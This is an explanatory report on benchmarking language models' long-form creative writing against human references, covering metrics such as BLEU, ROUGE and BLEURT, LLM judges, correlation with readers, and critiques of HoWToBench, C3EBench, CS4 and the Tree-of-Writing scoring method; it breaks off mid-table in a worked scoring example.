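# Testing language models' long-form creative writing against human-written texts

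## What these tests measure and the terms they use

A reference-based writing test measures how well a language model, a program that generates text from a written instruction, writes stories, essays, poems and similar texts. Test builders take a text that a person wrote and published, derive a task from it, and run the model on that task. They then score the output against the original text, called the human reference. Machine translation researchers have used this method for more than twenty years. It suits translation because a French sentence has a limited number of good English versions, whereas a creative writing task has far more good responses.

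*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) gives an example of a writing prompt in which a mirror shows people themselves and their future soulmate, but you see only yourself. One writer could turn this into a comedy about a vain man who takes the result as a compliment. Another could write about a widow who sees nobody beside her and is relieved. Both stories answer the prompt and could be excellent, but they might share little vocabulary beyond "mirror", so neither could be used as an answer key for marking the other.

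Real writers diverge in the same way. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, collected 303,358 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and other users reply with stories. The training portion has an average of 2.8 stories per prompt, some in the first person and some in the third, according to *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024). *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) uses 44 prompts from the same forum, with two pairs of human stories for each. Every story had at least 100 upvotes, and the two stories in a pair were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers had little time to borrow from one another. Upvotes measure popularity more than craft, but they show that readers approved of several answers to one prompt.

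Researchers call this the one-to-many issue. Because of it, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) saw no reliable way to automatically score open-ended tasks, such as continuing a story from its beginning. They therefore left such tasks out of *LOT*, their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for Chinese stories.

A human reference can still be useful, either as a target, where the score rises as the model's text comes to resemble it, or as a standard of quality, where the score depends on whether the model's text is as good as the reference, however different the two are. The widow's story fails if the comedy is the target, but it may win if the comedy is the standard. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for evaluating short Persian literary texts, includes a test of the second kind, in which a language model picks the better of a candidate and a reference on each of six dimensions. One weakness of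 using a reference as a standard is that the same story looks strong beside a mediocre reference and weak beside a masterpiece. The *CLIN* test reduces this problem by averaging three runs with different, randomly drawn references.

### Word overlap and learned metrics

The oldest automatic metrics count the words that a candidate text shares with a reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference. BLEU-1 uses only single words. ROUGE, which comes from the evaluation of summaries, in its basic form computes the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. *ROUGE* (2004) defines four variants, of which ROUGE-L is the most relevant here. It finds the longest sequence of words that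 both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Lin (2004) illustrated the difference with three short sentences. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate contains three of the reference's four words and one of its three two-word runs, so the n-gram versions of ROUGE score them equally, even though the second reverses who died. ROUGE-L scores the first candidate higher because it has three words in the same order as the reference, while the second has two. The sentence "an officer shot the attacker" is much closer in meaning to the reference than the reversed sentence is, but it would score lower on all of these measures because it shares only the word "the" with the reference.

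Learned metrics are meant to fix this. For *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) took BERT, an earlier neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, and trained it to predict human ratings. Each training example had a reference sentence, a candidate sentence and a human rating. For example, the reference might be "police killed the gunman" and the candidate "an officer shot the attacker", with a high rating. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human one. Because human ratings are scarce, the researchers first trained the network on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, made by filling in blanked-out words, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words at random.

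BLEURT's scores agreed with human ratings of translated sentences much better than BLEU's did. But BLEURT still measures likeness to a reference, and its developers built it for single sentences. Its training does not cover plot, pacing or whether an ending is satisfying, and a story that differs from the reference is as poor a match under BLEURT as under BLEU.

### LLM judges, rubrics and comparisons

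An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one text and returns a number, such as a 7 for the widow's story on a scale of 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two texts and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, it rates a text relative to a reference that it is also given. This report calls any judging reference-based if the prompt includes the human reference, and reference-free if it doesn't.

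The textbook recommends references mainly for factual questions, where the judge may not know the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a reference-guided prompt suited to such questions. It instructs the judge to compare an assistant's answer with the reference answer, identify and correct mistakes, and then give a score from 1 to 10. A judge of fiction needs a different instruction, because a story that has a widow where the reference has a vain man has not made a mistake. One of the prompts that Chhun and colleagues tested includes a human story on the same premise and tells the judge to use it only for reference, not to rate it.

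A rubric states in words what each score means. Chhun and colleagues' rubric for surprise runs from 1, for an ending that was obvious from the start or makes no sense, to 5, for an ending that surprised the reader but had enough clues to be predictable in hindsight. Some rubrics vary with the task. In *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes five criteria for each writing instruction, and a judge scores the text out of ten on each. The result is the average of these scores, and no human-written reference answer is used. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has judges score traits such as language and emotion against a human reference, where 1 to 4 means worse, 5 to 7 comparable and 8 to 10 superior, so a 6 there means something different from a 6 in *WritingBench*.

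Single scores are easy to average but coarse. If a judge gives both mirror stories a 7, the scores don't show which is better, but a pairwise comparison can. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) has the judge choose from five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one story, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either story is, since both could be dull. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models on one task need ten single scores, but 45 comparisons if every pair is compared.

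### Agreement with human readers

Whatever the method, its scores need a check against people. Researchers have readers rate a set of texts, run the automatic method on the same texts, and compute a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). Three coefficients recur in this literature. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

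r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the readers' score for text i, yᵢ is the automatic score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so only the order of the texts matters. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of texts that the two methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a correction).

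Suppose readers give four stories 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a judge gives them 5, 7, 6 and 10, swapping the order of the middle two. Pearson's r is 0.84, Spearman's coefficient is 0.80, and Kendall's is 0.67, because the judge orders five of the six pairs of stories as the readers do. Two papers' results can therefore differ only because they report different coefficients.

The level at which researchers correlate scores matters even more. System-level correlation compares the models' mean scores from readers with their mean scores from the automatic method. Text-level agreement compares readers' and the method's judgments of individual texts or pairs of texts. The invented scores below, for three models that each wrote on three prompts, show how much the two measures can differ.

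| Model | Readers' scores (prompts 1, 2, 3) | Readers' mean | Judge's scores (prompts 1, 2, 3) | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 6 | 4 | 7, 5, 3 | 5 |
| B | 7, 3, 5 | 5 | 6, 8, 4 | 6 |
| C | 6, 8, 4 | 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 7 |

The judge's and readers' mean scores rise together, so all three coefficients equal 1 at the system level. Across the nine individual texts, Pearson's r is only 0.07. When stories on the same prompt are compared in pairs, the judge agrees with the readers in three of nine cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge's errors on individual stories cancel out in the averages. With only three models, there is also a fair chance that the system-level agreement is luck, since a random ordering of three is correct one time in six.

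Such a judge could help someone choose between models, but not between two drafts. The gap also appears in real data. The best judge that Chhun and colleagues tested, a small open model, had an average Kendall correlation with readers of 0.70 at the system level and 0.25 for single stories. Judges have improved since, but *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) still reports Spearman correlations of only 0.44 to 0.63 on individual responses.

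### From overlap scores back to human references

Early work on story generation used metrics from translation. *A Skeleton-Based Model for Promoting Coherence Among Sentences in Narrative Story Generation* (2018) scored stories with BLEU. *LOT*, published in a journal in 2022, used BLEU and measures of word variety. For stories written from an outline, it also measured how well the text covered the outline and kept events in order. Some researchers doubted metrics like BLEU from the start. Feng and colleagues list BLEU and ROUGE as the metrics of the WritingPrompts collection, but Fan and colleagues had in fact called such overlap measures "not useful" for open-ended stories. Fan and colleagues instead measured how well a model predicted the next word of human stories and how strongly its own stories depended on the prompt.

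*UNION* (2020) then proposed a trained metric that needs no reference, to avoid the one-to-many issue. *OpenMEVA* (2021) found such metrics more competitive than reference-based ones on open-ended stories, although even the best correlated weakly with human judgments. From 2023, LLM judges became the main method. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) tested them on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written stories, and most later writing benchmarks used LLM judges to score texts without a human reference. In 2025 and 2026, several groups returned to using human texts, this time mostly as a standard of quality.

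The main examples below are two benchmarks from 2026 by largely the same researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Z.ai. HoWToBench consists of 1,302 Chinese writing instructions in 12 genres, from fiction and poetry to contracts. The instructions were derived from finished texts, a procedure called back-construction. A model fills gaps in a text (completion), writes from an outline (guided) or writes from a short instruction alone (open). A method called Tree-of-Writing then combines scores for individual traits into one score.

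*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced C3EBench, which has 1,258 samples in Chinese and English, also derived from professional human writing. Three of its four tasks correspond to completion, guided and open writing. In the fourth, the model revises a draft according to written criticism.

Both papers describe their subject as long or thousand-word writing, which here means a short story or an essay of a few pages. In HoWToBench, the human references for guided and open tasks average about 1,300 to 1,700 Chinese characters, depending on task and genre group, and the removed passages in completion tasks average 431. By the usual rule of thumb for translation, 1,700 characters is roughly 1,000 English words. That is many times the 109 words of an average outline-based story in *LOT*, but not much more than the 734 words of an average WritingPrompts story. The Chinese references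 for C3EBench's open task are slightly longer, averaging 1,857 characters, and the longest has just under 4,000. The tests don't cover the problems of keeping characters and plot consistent over the hundreds of pages of a novel.

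## Completion, guided and open tasks: how the amount of input sets the difficulty

Every task in HoWToBench has up to three parts. The instruction, I, names the genre and the job. The grounding information, G, is anything else the model receives, such as an outline. R is the human reference, which the tested model never sees. Feng and colleagues write the model's output as

W = LLM(I, G)

and judges then score W against R. Although R is missing from the right-hand side, it shapes everything there, because the benchmark's builders derived both I and G from it.

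The three task types differ mainly in G, which is the text around a gap in completion tasks, the outline in guided tasks, and empty in open tasks. Feng and colleagues number them Levels I to III and describe them as increasingly difficult, since a model given less input has to invent more. That is plausible, but the levels also differ in other ways, and C3EBench produces a different order of difficulty.

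### Building the tasks

For a completion task, annotators remove up to ten whole paragraphs from a human text by hand. The remaining text, with a marker at each gap, becomes G, and the removed paragraphs become R. The instruction is a fixed template that names the genre and tells the model to fill the gaps with attention to the context.

The paper's example is an opinion article about innovation in China. The missing passage tells how, around 1960, foreign sellers wanted the equivalent of 3 kilograms of gold, or 6 tons of shrimp, for a 3-kilogram set of machine bearings. It then draws two lessons about dependence on imported technology. The next paragraph begins "There are many more stories like this." A model that fills the gap with general remarks about innovation fails, because "stories like this" would refer to nothing. Its passage doesn't have to mention the bearings, but it needs a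 story about foreign technology in the article's tone. The story should also be true, since the guidelines for human raters penalize factual errors.

For guided and open tasks, a language model works backwards from the finished text:

(S, T, G) = BackConstruct(R)

S is a one-sentence summary, T is a theme of at most five words, and G is a list of requirements based on the traits of the genre. Feng and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this step and gave it one worked example. For fiction, Gemini had to summarize the plot, then describe the main characters, the theme, the style, the intended emotional effect and what makes the story original, using at most 100 words per item and 100 words for each of up to five characters. S and T then go into a template: write a text of this genre about T, S, in roughly this many words. An open task uses this instruction alone, and a guided task adds G.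 Human experts revise whatever is unclear, unnatural or irrelevant to the reference.

The name back-construction comes from back-translation, in which a system translates a finished sentence back into another language to obtain a matching pair. Back-construction guarantees that every instruction has at least one good answer, but it also gives the human text an advantage. The human text fits the instruction because it was written freely and the instruction was then derived from it, whereas the tested model has to work out what the instruction requires.

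The table gives the number of tasks and the average lengths in Chinese characters. Creative genres include fiction, poetry and argumentative essays, and functional ones include letters, reports and contracts. The last column is the combined length of I and G divided by the length of R.

| Task and genres | Tasks | Instruction | Grounding information | Reference | Input per character of reference |
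|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, creative | 379 | 44 | 2,016 | 431 | 4.8 |
| Guided, creative | 277 | 89 | 318 | 1,608 | 0.25 |
| Guided, functional | 179 | 86 | 467 | 1,335 | 0.41 |
| Open, creative | 282 | 89 | none | 1,726 | 0.05 |
| Open, functional | 185 | 92 | none | 1,374 | 0.07 |

In creative genres, a model receives almost five characters of input for every character of the reference in a completion task. In a guided task it receives one character of input for every four in the reference, and in an open task one for every 19.

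### One essay as three tasks

The paper's guided example comes from a prose piece called "The Human World in April". The instruction requests about 2,000 characters on a protagonist who is torn between ideals and reality during the April rainy season, and who searches for the meaning of life. The outline adds four descriptions:

- The language should be poetic and philosophical, rich in metaphor, with a slow rhythm.
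- The protagonist is a sensitive, introverted young idealist, often confused and anxious.
- The rain is constant, and the damp and cold symbolize the protagonist's confusion.
- The theme is how to keep one's ideals under the pressure of reality.

The human text contains much that is in neither the instruction nor the outline. Its narrator compares the overcast sky to a silent film. The world had seemed like a poem, but further on the narrator finds a desert where people dug too deep, and starts counting the grains of sand. Then the narrator closes their eyes and imagines a river full of stars and pear trees in bloom, where there is no need to count sand.

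Feng and colleagues present the piece only as a guided task. The other two rows below show what a model would receive if they had used it for an open or a completion task.

| Task | Instruction | Grounding information | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | About 2,000 characters of prose on a protagonist torn between ideals and reality in the April rains | None | The whole piece |
| Guided | The same | The four descriptions above | The whole piece |
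| Completion | Fill the marked gap in this prose piece, with attention to the context | The piece without, for example, the paragraph about the desert | The missing paragraph |

A model could write about a law graduate who wants to paint and watches the rain from an office window in both the open and guided versions, but the guided version requires the graduate to be introverted and the prose to be rich in metaphor. The outline sets the mood and style but hardly any events or images, so nobody could guess the desert from it.

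The completion version is much narrower. The silent film comes before the gap and the remark about not having to count sand comes after it, so the new paragraph has to lead from the rain to the sand. A beautiful paragraph about wet streets that never reached the sand would fail here, though it might be the best part of an open essay. The model gets far more information from this context than from the outline, but it can also go wrong in more ways.

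### How open the open tasks are

An open instruction still gives the model a topic, a one-sentence summary and, according to the template, a target length, all taken from the reference. These are some of the biggest decisions a writer makes.

The paper's example of an open task is an article about supporting characters who become more popular than the leads in Chinese television dramas. The instruction, printed without a target length, is to discuss the reasons for the trend, its effects and its lessons for film and television. It also includes the main argument, that the trend reflects audiences' better taste and their demand for quality. The human article has three parts, which cover why supporting characters catch on, whether this is good or worrying, and what writers and directors can learn from it. The instruction therefore contains the article's thesis and most of its structure, even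 though the task is classed as open.

The premises in the WritingPrompts collection leave much more to the writer. The prompt about the mirror that shows a person's soulmate doesn't supply an ending or a point, so each writer has to come up with both. In HoWToBench's open tasks, the summary usually supplies the central idea, so a high score shows that a model can carry out someone else's idea well but is little evidence that it can think of a good one.

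Without a target length, a judge might have to compare a 400-character sketch with a 2,000-character story. But setting one also removes from the task a common problem for writers of short fiction, which is judging how much text an idea can support.

### Other differences between the levels

The main change from guided to open tasks appears to be the removal of the outline, since the instructions for creative genres average 89 characters at both levels. However, Feng and colleagues do not state whether guided and open tasks come from the same source texts. The two sets can't match exactly, because there are 277 guided and 282 open tasks in creative genres, and 179 guided and 185 open tasks in functional ones.

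Judging roughly by average length, the guided texts in functional genres could be the open texts minus six, which would have to average about 2,500 characters. This is unlikely in creative genres, where the five additional open references would have to average about 8,300 characters, almost five times the usual length. However, the experts also replaced some human references with model-written texts they considered better, which may have shifted the averages. The guided and open sets may still overlap, but some of the difference between their scores could come from different source texts.

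The step from completion to guided tasks involves many more changes:

- The model writes almost four times as much text.
- Functional genres appear for the first time.
- Judges add a score for format, which completion tasks don't have.
- The source texts are shorter. Adding the context to the removed passages gives about 2,450 characters for completion tasks, compared with about 1,600 for guided tasks in creative genres.

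A model may therefore do better on completion tasks because a short passage gives it fewer chances to become incoherent, or worse because the passage has to fit its surroundings exactly. The results only partly support the idea that difficulty rises from completion to guided to open tasks. All ten models that Feng and colleagues tested score lower on open tasks than on guided ones, but six of them score higher on guided tasks than on completion.

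### C3EBench: a different order of difficulty

C3EBench, by Feng and colleagues, contains 350 completion tasks (labelled "cloze"), 299 guided tasks ("expand"), 299 open tasks ("end-to-end") and 310 revision tasks ("edit").

The completion tasks have a stricter rule for choosing the gap. A language model, prompted to act as a literary editor, selects the best-written continuous passage, which should make up 20% to 50% of the text. Human annotators then use this selection to build the task. The English passages average about 30% of the combined text, but the Chinese ones average only about 17%, so the builders don't seem to have enforced the lower limit in Chinese.

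All 14 models tested score lowest on completion, the task type that HoWToBench places at its easiest level. Feng and colleagues attribute this to missing instructions, arguing that models follow explicit requirements well but struggle to infer them from the surrounding text.

The choice of passages could also contribute, since a model has to match the best part of each text. But the passage about the gold-priced bearings appears as an example in both papers, so the two benchmarks share at least some material. The scoring could also explain the difference. On C3EBench's completion tasks, a score of 6 or 7 means that the text is equal to the human passage or slightly better. On open tasks, the same score means that the text fully satisfies the instruction in smooth prose, which is much easier for a current model. A 4.5 on completion and a 7.4 on an open task therefore don't show that completion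 is harder, let alone by 2.9 points.

C3EBench's open tasks are also more restrictive than their name suggests. The prompt used to back-construct them requires an instruction, within 100 words, that would lead a model to reproduce the original's theme, tone and organization as closely as possible. One resulting task is to write an academic essay of about 1,300 words comparing autism and Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. The instruction already outlines the essay, with labeled sections on each condition's definition, causes, characteristics, diagnosis and treatment.

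The instructions for guided tasks may be up to 300 words long and include the structure of the text. In English, they are on average almost four times as long as those for open tasks, not counting the separate outline. Thirteen of the 14 models score higher with this extra guidance, mostly by less than half a point.

The researchers make the draft for an edit task by having a language model fill a gap in a human text. Experts compare the draft with the original passage and write a critique meant to move it closer to the original, without mentioning that an original exists. G consists of the draft and the critique, so the critique gives the model some information about the original.

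This advice can be hard to follow. In the paper's shortened example, the draft mentions "budget shortfalls" in a passage on California's health care crisis, and the critique calls for specific figures, such as the size of the deficit. The human text gives $35 billion for 2003 and $41 billion for 2010. The model receives neither number, so it must recall a figure or invent one.

### CS4: more input as a harder test

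An earlier benchmark, *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024), made the task harder by adding requirements to the prompt, because a model can otherwise produce an impressive story by retelling one from its training data. There are many stories about dragons to borrow from, but fewer that also involve love and the sea. With 39 requirements, there is probably no story that meets them all, so the model has to compose something new.

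The researchers collected 50 ideas for realistic fiction from a website for authors, and 50 prompts with human stories from the WritingPrompts collection. GPT-4 wrote 39 constraints for each idea and prompt. For the WritingPrompts half, it derived the constraints from the human story, an early case of back-construction. Deriving them from an existing story made it more likely that a single story could satisfy all of them.

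When Atmakuru and colleagues first tried back-construction, GPT-4 turned the human story into constraints one sentence at a time. A model could have turned these constraints back into sentences and produced nearly the same story. The researchers therefore changed the prompt so that constraints covered several sentences and did not follow the order of events. HoWToBench's outlines mostly avoid this problem because they describe general traits.

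Each prompt came in five versions, with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints, for a total of 500 prompts. Each larger set of constraints included the smaller ones. GPT-4 wrote a base story of under 500 words for each idea without seeing the constraints, and the tested model then revised the story to meet them in about 500 words. The base story made the results easier to compare and discouraged models from reciting the original. A model had about 71 words per constraint when there were 7 constraints and about 13 when there were 39.

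The main score multiplies a story's coherence by the share of constraints that it meets, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

QUCₙ = coherence × share of n constraints met

The drop in QUC from 7 to 39 constraints, QUC₇ − QUC₃₉, is then used as a measure of creativity, where a smaller drop counts as more creative. The table shows results for four small models of the time, on constraints derived from human stories.

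| Model | 7 constraints | 39 constraints | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-7B Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Gemma ranks behind Mistral and LLaMA-2 with 7 constraints but narrowly ahead of them with 39, so a test that used only short prompts would have ranked these models differently. The models also failed in different ways. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer of the constraints.

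However, the drop is a doubtful measure of creativity. OLMo Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, has a smaller drop than Mistral, but only because its stories were poor from the start. A model can also meet some constraints without inventing anything. Atmakuru and colleagues found that the constraints every OLMo version met were usually specific events or matters of style and tone, which a model could copy into the story. They also did not test human writers. A person given 39 requirements and 500 words would probably write a worse story too, so the results don't show whether models cope with constraints worse than people do.

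### Why more input can help and hinder

HoWToBench and C3EBench's guided tasks treat input mainly as help, while CS4 treats it as a source of difficulty. Both views make sense, because a detail in a prompt saves the writer a decision but also adds a requirement. Whether it makes the task easier or harder depends on the detail, the space available and what the judges reward.

With the outline for the April essay, the model doesn't have to invent a protagonist. But the outline also states that the cold and damp symbolize the protagonist's confusion. If the model copies that explanation into the essay, the symbol loses its effect because readers can no longer discover its meaning for themselves.

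A guided example from C3EBench has a similar drawback. It calls for a love poem in four quatrains that moves from questions about the past to an intimate scene in the present and ends with the partner's reassuring words. This plan helps a weak writer avoid a shapeless poem, but it also prevents a strong writer from finding a better ending.

The effect of adding detail to the prompt also depends on the scoring. When a judge compares the output with a human reference, details from that reference are likely to help, because they direct the model towards a plan that has already worked. If the score counts how many requirements a story meets, as in CS4, each new detail is another requirement the story can fail to meet.

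HoWToBench provides some evidence that longer input doesn't reliably help. In its guided tasks, input length and overall score have a correlation of −0.44, so texts written from longer inputs tend to score lower. The correlation is −0.15 for open tasks and close to zero for completion tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that models can't produce high-quality writing just by receiving more information.

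The correlation doesn't show that longer outlines caused the lower scores. Functional outlines are longer than creative ones on average, so the correlation partly reflects differences between genres. In fiction, the back-construction prompt allows up to 100 words for every main character, so a long outline often means a large cast. A story of 1,600 Chinese characters with five important people in it is difficult to write with any outline. CS4 avoids this problem by keeping the story idea and the base story the same while adding constraints. HoWToBench could do something similar by giving models a short and a long outline of the same human text.

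## Scoring content, format and overall impression separately: the Tree-of-Writing

The Tree-of-Writing, HoWToBench's scoring method, rates each text on eight traits and combines the ratings into one total. Feng and colleagues designed it because a judge that gives a single overall score may give the most weight to plot in one story and to language in the next. Their method uses explicit numerical weights that a reader can check.

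The tree has three branches. Content covers the opening and ending, language, logic and emotion. Format covers plot, paragraphing and headings. Impression is one rating of the whole text. Scoring takes four steps:

1. A language model reads the writing instruction and gives each trait a weight.
2. An LLM judge scores the text on one trait at a time, with a separate prompt for each. A short program checks the headings.
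3. Weighted sums of the trait scores give a content score and a format score.
4. An average of content, format and impression gives the total.

Written out, this is

Content = w₁ · opening and ending + w₂ · language + w₃ · logic + w₄ · emotion

Format = v₁ · plot + v₂ · paragraphing + v₃ · headings

Total = a · Content + b · Format + c · Impression

The four w's add up to 1, as do the three v's. Completion tasks have no format branch, so only content and impression count there.

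*TOWER* (2024) had already used a tree to weight criteria. A language model arranges questions about a text in a tree, and each question's weight is 1 divided by its level. For example, whether the text is a letter might be a question at level 1, with a weight of 1, and whether the letter is warm and supportive might be at level 2, with a weight of ½. The Tree-of-Writing uses its tree only to group traits, and a model sets new weights for each instruction.

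Scoring traits one by one is expensive. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, the Tree-of-Writing cost $7.34 and a single prompt with a detailed rubric cost $1.31. Setting the weights accounted for only $0.32 of the difference.

### How a model sets the weights

The weighting prompt contains the instruction and a short description of each of the four content traits. Weights have at most two decimal places and should normally lie between 0 and 1, but in rare cases may go as low as −1. In the prompt's example of argumentative writing, emotion might get a weight between 0 and 0.1 because it can interfere with a rigorous argument.

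In practice, the opening and ending get about 10% of the content weight in every genre. The weight of logic varies a good deal, even within most genres. Some of this variation makes sense, since a detective story depends more on logic than a story about a rainy afternoon does.

But the weighting model receives very little information about some tasks. Completion instructions differ only in the genre, so the model receives the same input for every fiction task, and any difference between the weights it gives them is random. In guided tasks, an outline like the one for the April essay may call for prose rich in metaphor, but this can't raise the weight given to language if the model receives only the instruction.

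Feng and colleagues write that a model also sets the weights of the format traits, but their published prompt lists only the content traits. It is therefore unclear how the method weights plot relative to headings.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models struggle to weight a whole list of criteria at once, and has them compare two at a time instead. The model answers each question twice, with the criteria in both orders, and a criterion counts as more important only if the two answers agree. It should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as twice as much. These ratios are rarely fully consistent with each other, so the researchers put them in a matrix and use its principal eigenvector as a single set of weights that roughly matches them all.

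Suppose that language and emotion matter equally in a short story, logic matters less, and the opening and ending matter least. With a ratio of 2 for each unequal pair, the weights are 0.33 each for language and emotion, 0.20 for logic and 0.14 for the opening and ending. On six benchmarks of human or other known preferences between two responses, Yang and colleagues found that their weights identified the preferred response more reliably than equal weights or weights a model assigned directly. The benchmarks include research questions, chat and instruction following, so the gain may not carry over to fiction.

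### The content traits

The table lists the eight traits and the score that the human reference represents on each.

| Trait | Branch | Possible scores | Human reference counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and ending | Content | 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Language and rhetoric | Content | 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Logic | Content | 1 to 10 | 8 |
| Emotion | Content | 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Plot | Format | 1 to 10 | 6 |
| Paragraphing | Format | 0, 5 or 10 | Judge doesn't see it |
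| Headings | Format | 0, 5 or 10 | Program doesn't use it |
| Impression | Impression | 1 to 10 | No score stated |

For each content trait, the judge receives the instruction, the human reference and the model's text. It first compares the strengths and weaknesses of the two texts, then gives a whole-number score and a reason. When the reference counts as 6, a score of 5 or 6 means the texts are about equal, and 7 or 8 means the model's text is better. In the paper's summary of the rubrics, however, a 7 still counts as comparable.

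**Opening and ending.** The opening should attract the reader, introduce the topic, suit the audience, avoid clichés and create a mood. The ending should summarize the main ideas, deepen the theme, leave a strong impression, echo the opening and avoid repetition. This list suits an essay better than a story. The story about the widow at the mirror could end with her turning the mirror to the wall, and explaining what that meant would spoil it. The weighting prompt describes a good ending as one that goes beyond summary, so the two prompts are inconsistent. The trait also makes little sense for completion tasks, where the model writes passages from the middle of a text.

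**Language and rhetoric.** The judge looks for a varied vocabulary, precise descriptions and rhetorical devices that fit the context. Repetitive wording, forced metaphors and mechanical connectors such as "firstly, secondly, lastly" count against the text. The judge deducts a fixed two points for mixing English words into Chinese sentences and one for leaving an abbreviation like "WC" untranslated, but "KFC" and "NBA" are allowed.

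**Logic.** This covers a consistent point of view, coherent reasoning, and a consistent style and tone. The human reference counts as 8, and the judge starts from there. It can add up to two points if the model's text is clearly better, and it deducts points for flaws:

- none or one minor flaw: 0 to 3 points
- one or two minor flaws: 3 to 6 points
- two or more minor flaws, or one serious flaw: 6 to 8 points

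These ranges overlap, so a single minor flaw can lower the score by anywhere from zero to six points. A deduction of eight would leave a score of 0, which is not on the scale. The prompt gives detailed examples for arguments, speeches, application letters and reports, but none for fiction, where a typical logical flaw would be a character who acts without a motive or knows something that nobody has told them.

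**Emotion.** Good texts convey emotion through events, scenery and characters, in a tone that suits the intended reader. Texts lose points if the emotion is missing, exaggerated or unnatural.

The paper also describes a fifth content trait, covering factual accuracy and well-chosen examples, but the weighting prompt leaves it out and the appendix has no scoring prompt for it. In the completion task about machine bearings, a model could therefore invent a price for imported equipment without losing points for factual accuracy.

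### Plot, paragraphing, headings and impression

The format branch oddly includes plot. The judge assesses structure and transitions, but also tension, foreshadowing, the originality of the theme and whether the characters are stiff, so much of a story's format score depends on its content.

Plot scoring is also confusing. The prompt sets the human reference at 6 and has the judge choose a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparison. It also sets deductions of three points for a minor problem and six for a serious one, but doesn't explain how these fit with the comparison. The paper's main text describes a third system, in which every format trait, including plot, gets 0, 5 or 10.

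For paragraphing, the judge sees the instruction and the model's text but not the human reference. It checks for paragraphs of more than 500 Chinese characters, chapters that are longer than all the others combined, and texts made up mostly of one-sentence paragraphs. Paragraphs should ideally exceed 50 characters and chapters 800. The judge gives a rating x of 1, 2 or 3, and the method converts it with the formula

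y = 5(x − 1)

so that the ratings become 0, 5 and 10. A judge that changes its mind by one step therefore moves the score by five points. Stories with a lot of dialogue are at risk, because each line of speech usually gets its own short paragraph. The prompt does allow short paragraphs for rhythm or tone, so much depends on how generously the judge applies this exception.

A program checks the headings by pattern matching, looking for lines that begin with certain characters. It recognizes headings marked with one to six # signs, two common styles of Chinese numbered headings, numbered lists, and bulleted lists that use hyphens. It gives each match a level and arranges the matches in a tree, with each subheading under its heading. A text gets 10 if its headings pass all the checks, 5 if it has few or no headings, and 0 if the levels are wrong or if bullet points interrupt continuous prose.

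The patterns are crude. A line that begins "3.5 million people" counts as item 3 of a numbered list, and a row of three hyphens, a common way to mark a scene break, counts as a bullet point. Headings in bold type match none of the patterns. The published code builds the tree but doesn't include the rules that turn it into a score, so it is unclear how often such mistakes lower the score. A bigger problem for fiction is that a short story without headings gets a 5, although most short stories don't need any.

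The impression prompt lists as criteria the appeal of the opening and ending, fluency and coherence, paragraph structure, and avoiding too many bullet points. The judge sees the human reference, but the prompt doesn't assign it a score. According to the paper's summary of the rubrics, impression also covers whether the text meets the instruction's requirements, but the prompt doesn't mention this. None of the prompts has the judge check whether the text is close to the requested length.

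A more serious problem is that the prompts have places for the instruction, the human reference and the model's text, but none for the grounding information (an outline or the text around a gap). If the instruction's place holds only the instruction, the judge of a completion task doesn't receive the text before and after the passage. For the article about bearings, only the human passage would indicate that a story belongs in the gap. In other texts, the judge might reject a passage that differs from the human one but fits just as well.

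### A worked example

Suppose the task is to write a short story about the widow and the mirror. A model's story has richer language than the human reference, but the narration switches from "she" to "I" halfway through without explanation, and a neighbor turns up inside a locked house. The scores and weights below are invented.

| Trait | Finding | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
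| Opening and ending | About equal to the reference | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Language | Better than the reference | 7 | 0.35 | 2.45 |
| Logic | Two minor flaws, four points deducted | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Emotion | About equal to the reference | 6 | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| **Content** | | | 1.00 | **5.95** |
| Plot | About equal to the reference | 6 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Headings | None | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
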